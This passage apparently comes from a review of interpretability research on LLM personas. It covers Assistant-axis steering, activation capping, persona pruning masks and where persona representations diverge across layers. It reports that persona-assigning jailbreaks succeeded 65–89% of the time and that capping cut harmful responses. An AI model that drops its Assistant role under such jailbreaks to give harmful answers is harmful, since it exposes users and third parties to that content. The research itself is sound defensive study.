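Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model, but with steering it answered as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Jailbreaks that assign a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and steering towards the Assistant reduced the harmful answers they produced.

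Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were already fine. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual-stream vector, v is the axis (assumed to have length 1) and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5 and h has a component of 3 along the axis, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 5. If the component is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

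They set τ to the 25th percentile of values across their role-play and Assistant replies. Capping layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64, or 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so the reduction may be slightly overstated. The chosen layers are where capping works best, which need not be where the persona originates.

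A change along the axis shows that the model has left the Assistant persona, but not which persona has replaced it. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis is enough to check features like those behind Immersive Simulation Mode, which Danilov and colleagues tested with a similar direction. Distinguishing the pirate from the old sailor would require vectors for those two roles.

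### Removing weights instead of adding directions

Pruning tests whether a subset of the model's weights is enough to express a persona. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, the researchers run the model on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of a persona and give every weight a score:

score = |w| × a

Here w is the weight and a is the average size of the activation it multiplies. For each output of a layer, the method keeps the weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This gives a binary mask for each persona without retraining.

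Suppose one output has four weights of 0.5, −2, 1 and 0.2, and the mask keeps the two with the highest scores. On pirate text, the inputs have average sizes of 4, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the scores are 2, 1.6, 1 and 0.2, and the mask keeps the first and second weights. On the Assistant's text, the first input has an average size of 1, so the first weight's score falls to 0.5 and the mask keeps the second and third weights. A contrastive version compares two opposing personas and assigns each weight to the persona for which it scores higher.

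Prompting scored 45.5% on a test of whether Llama 3 8B gives the answers a power-seeking persona would give. Ordinary masks scored 57.0% to 59.5%, the best contrastive mask 60.5%, and fine-tuning 69.5%. The masks also beat prompting on multiple-choice questions about how characters from *Friends*, *Sherlock* and other fiction would respond. However, the prompting scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are identical to two decimal places for all five works of fiction. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the masks' advantage on these questions is uncertain.

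The masks are weaker evidence of separate subnetworks than the paper's title suggests. For Llama 2 13B, the researchers made masks for the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, which sort people along four either-or dimensions. Masks for opposite poles of a dimension differed by only 0.75% to 1.34%. The difference was largest between introverts and extraverts, and slightly larger in MLPs than in attention layers.

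Pruning also changed the model much more than the choice of persona did. At layer 25 of 40, activations under the masks for two neighbouring types, INFJ and INFP, had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each other but only 0.44 with those of the unpruned model. A mask made from neutral text would show how much of the new behaviour comes from pruning in general, regardless of persona.

If a model pruned with the pirate mask kept the pirate's voice, and one pruned with a neutral mask of the same size lost it, that would support the claim that the weights kept by the pirate mask are sufficient for the persona. It wouldn't show how those weights are connected, and a large overlap with the sailor's mask would be evidence against their being specific to the pirate. One could also run the prompt used to build a persona's attribution graph through the pruned model and check whether the graph's features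 are still active.

### Where personas differ most

Cintas and colleagues gave three unmodified 32-layer chat models statements that a person with a certain personality, ethical theory or political view would or wouldn't agree with. They used 600 statements for each of 14 personas. They recorded the residual stream at the last token, reduced it to its principal components and measured how far apart the two groups of statements were at each layer. The groups were furthest apart between layers 20 and 31.

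Their conclusion that large differences appear only in the final third of the layers depends on the measure. For the five personality traits in Llama 3 8B, the distance between the groups' centres grows from about 0.4 at layer 1 to about 27 at layer 31. But residual-stream vectors usually become longer with depth, which increases distances even when the groups overlap just as much. The silhouette score avoids this problem by comparing the distance between groups with the spread within them. On its scale of −1 to 1, the score rises only from 0.50–0.64 to 0.79–0.81, so the groups are already fairly distinct at layer 1, perhaps because of differences in wording.

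Cintas and colleagues also looked for the coordinates of the last layer's vector that best identify each persona. The five ethical theories share 17.6% of all coordinates, the four political views share 9.4%, and the five personality traits share 7.6%. This supports their finding that political views are more distinct than ethical ones. However, individual coordinates of the residual stream may not correspond to any meaningful concept.

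The models in this study read statements about personas without playing any of them, so the results can support only an activity claim.

### Early processing and late divergence

*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) reports that the effects of a role and a task are nearly additive in a band of early to middle layers, at the last token of the prompt and the first two tokens of the reply. Xu takes the activation for a baseline role and task, adds one vector for the change of role and another for the change of task, and puts the sum back into the model. The output is close to what a prompt with the new role and task produces. This is compatible with the preschool student's "I don't know", which required both the child persona and a hard problem, because later layers could still apply a threshold to the sum.

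| Study | Models | What the researchers did | Where they found the largest effect or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poonia and Jain | Llama 3.2 1B | Patched activations between personas | MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 of 16 |
| Xu | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 3B | Replaced activations where the reply begins | Early to middle layers |
| Izawa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Steered attention outputs and heads | Layer 20 of 28 and layer 14 of 32 |
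| Lu and colleagues | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Capped activations along the Assistant Axis | Layers 46–53 of 64 and 56–71 of 80 |
| Cintas and colleagues | Three 32-layer models | Compared activations on statements | Layers 20–31 |

The SAE studies cover a similar range of layers, from layer 9 of 34 for the clearest features of Immersive Simulation Mode to layers 21–24 of 26 for Murugan's signature features.

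Early processing and late divergence are compatible, because patching identifies where a difference starts to matter, while Cintas and colleagues look for where it is largest. Suppose two personas differ by 1 unit after layer 2, and every later layer increases the difference by 10%. After 30 more layers, the difference is 1.1³⁰, or about 17 units. It is largest at the end, although its cause was in place by layer 2. The two kinds of study also examine different tokens. The persona word is in the system prompt, while the late differences are at the end of the text.

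*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a sequence that would connect them. According to its lay summary, the model first gathers clues about the requested character, then combines them into a stable intention and finally turns this into words. The summary gives no layers, models or effect sizes, so matching these stages to the early MLPs, the middle attention layers and the late layers would be a guess.

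The summary also suggests that characters often drift back to the Assistant in long conversations because the requested persona, though still present inside the model, is too weak to overcome the default. Strengthening the persona during generation made characters more consistent and largely preserved general reasoning. Lu and colleagues cite a different explanation from earlier work, that the model attends less and less to the system prompt. Measuring the pirate vector's strength and the attention to "pirate" on every turn could help distinguish the two explanations. If both fall together, the earlier explanation is more likely. If the vector stays strong while the replies return to the Assistant's manner, the problem must arise later in the model's computation.

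These studies don't show how the stages fit together, because each used different models, personas and measures. Even within Izawa and colleagues' study, the critical layer is less than halfway through Llama but more than two thirds of the way through Qwen. To find out, researchers could patch every combination of layer and token position in one model while it generates text in character.

The model would answer the same questions as a pirate and as a teacher. Every reply would start with the same neutral words, so that pirate vocabulary in the opening couldn't sustain the persona. The researcher would then intervene at one layer and one group of tokens: the role word, the tokens just before the reply, or the opening words. There, the researcher would swap only the component along the direction that separates the two personas between the two runs, because swapping the entire vector would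 also transfer the topic and the next word. The swap would stop after the opening, and blind graders would judge the voice in the rest of each reply.

If early processing and late divergence are steps in one sequence, swapping activations at the role word should change the voice only when the swap is made in early layers. Swapping at the tokens just before the reply should start to work in the middle layers, after attention has carried the information there. In the last third of the layers, a swap should affect the next word but not the rest of the reply. If a late swap makes the teacher talk like a pirate for the whole reply, while early and middle swaps do nothing, the late layers do more than choose the wording. The same swaps between a pirate and an old sailor would show whether those two characters separate at the same layers as the pirate and the teacher.
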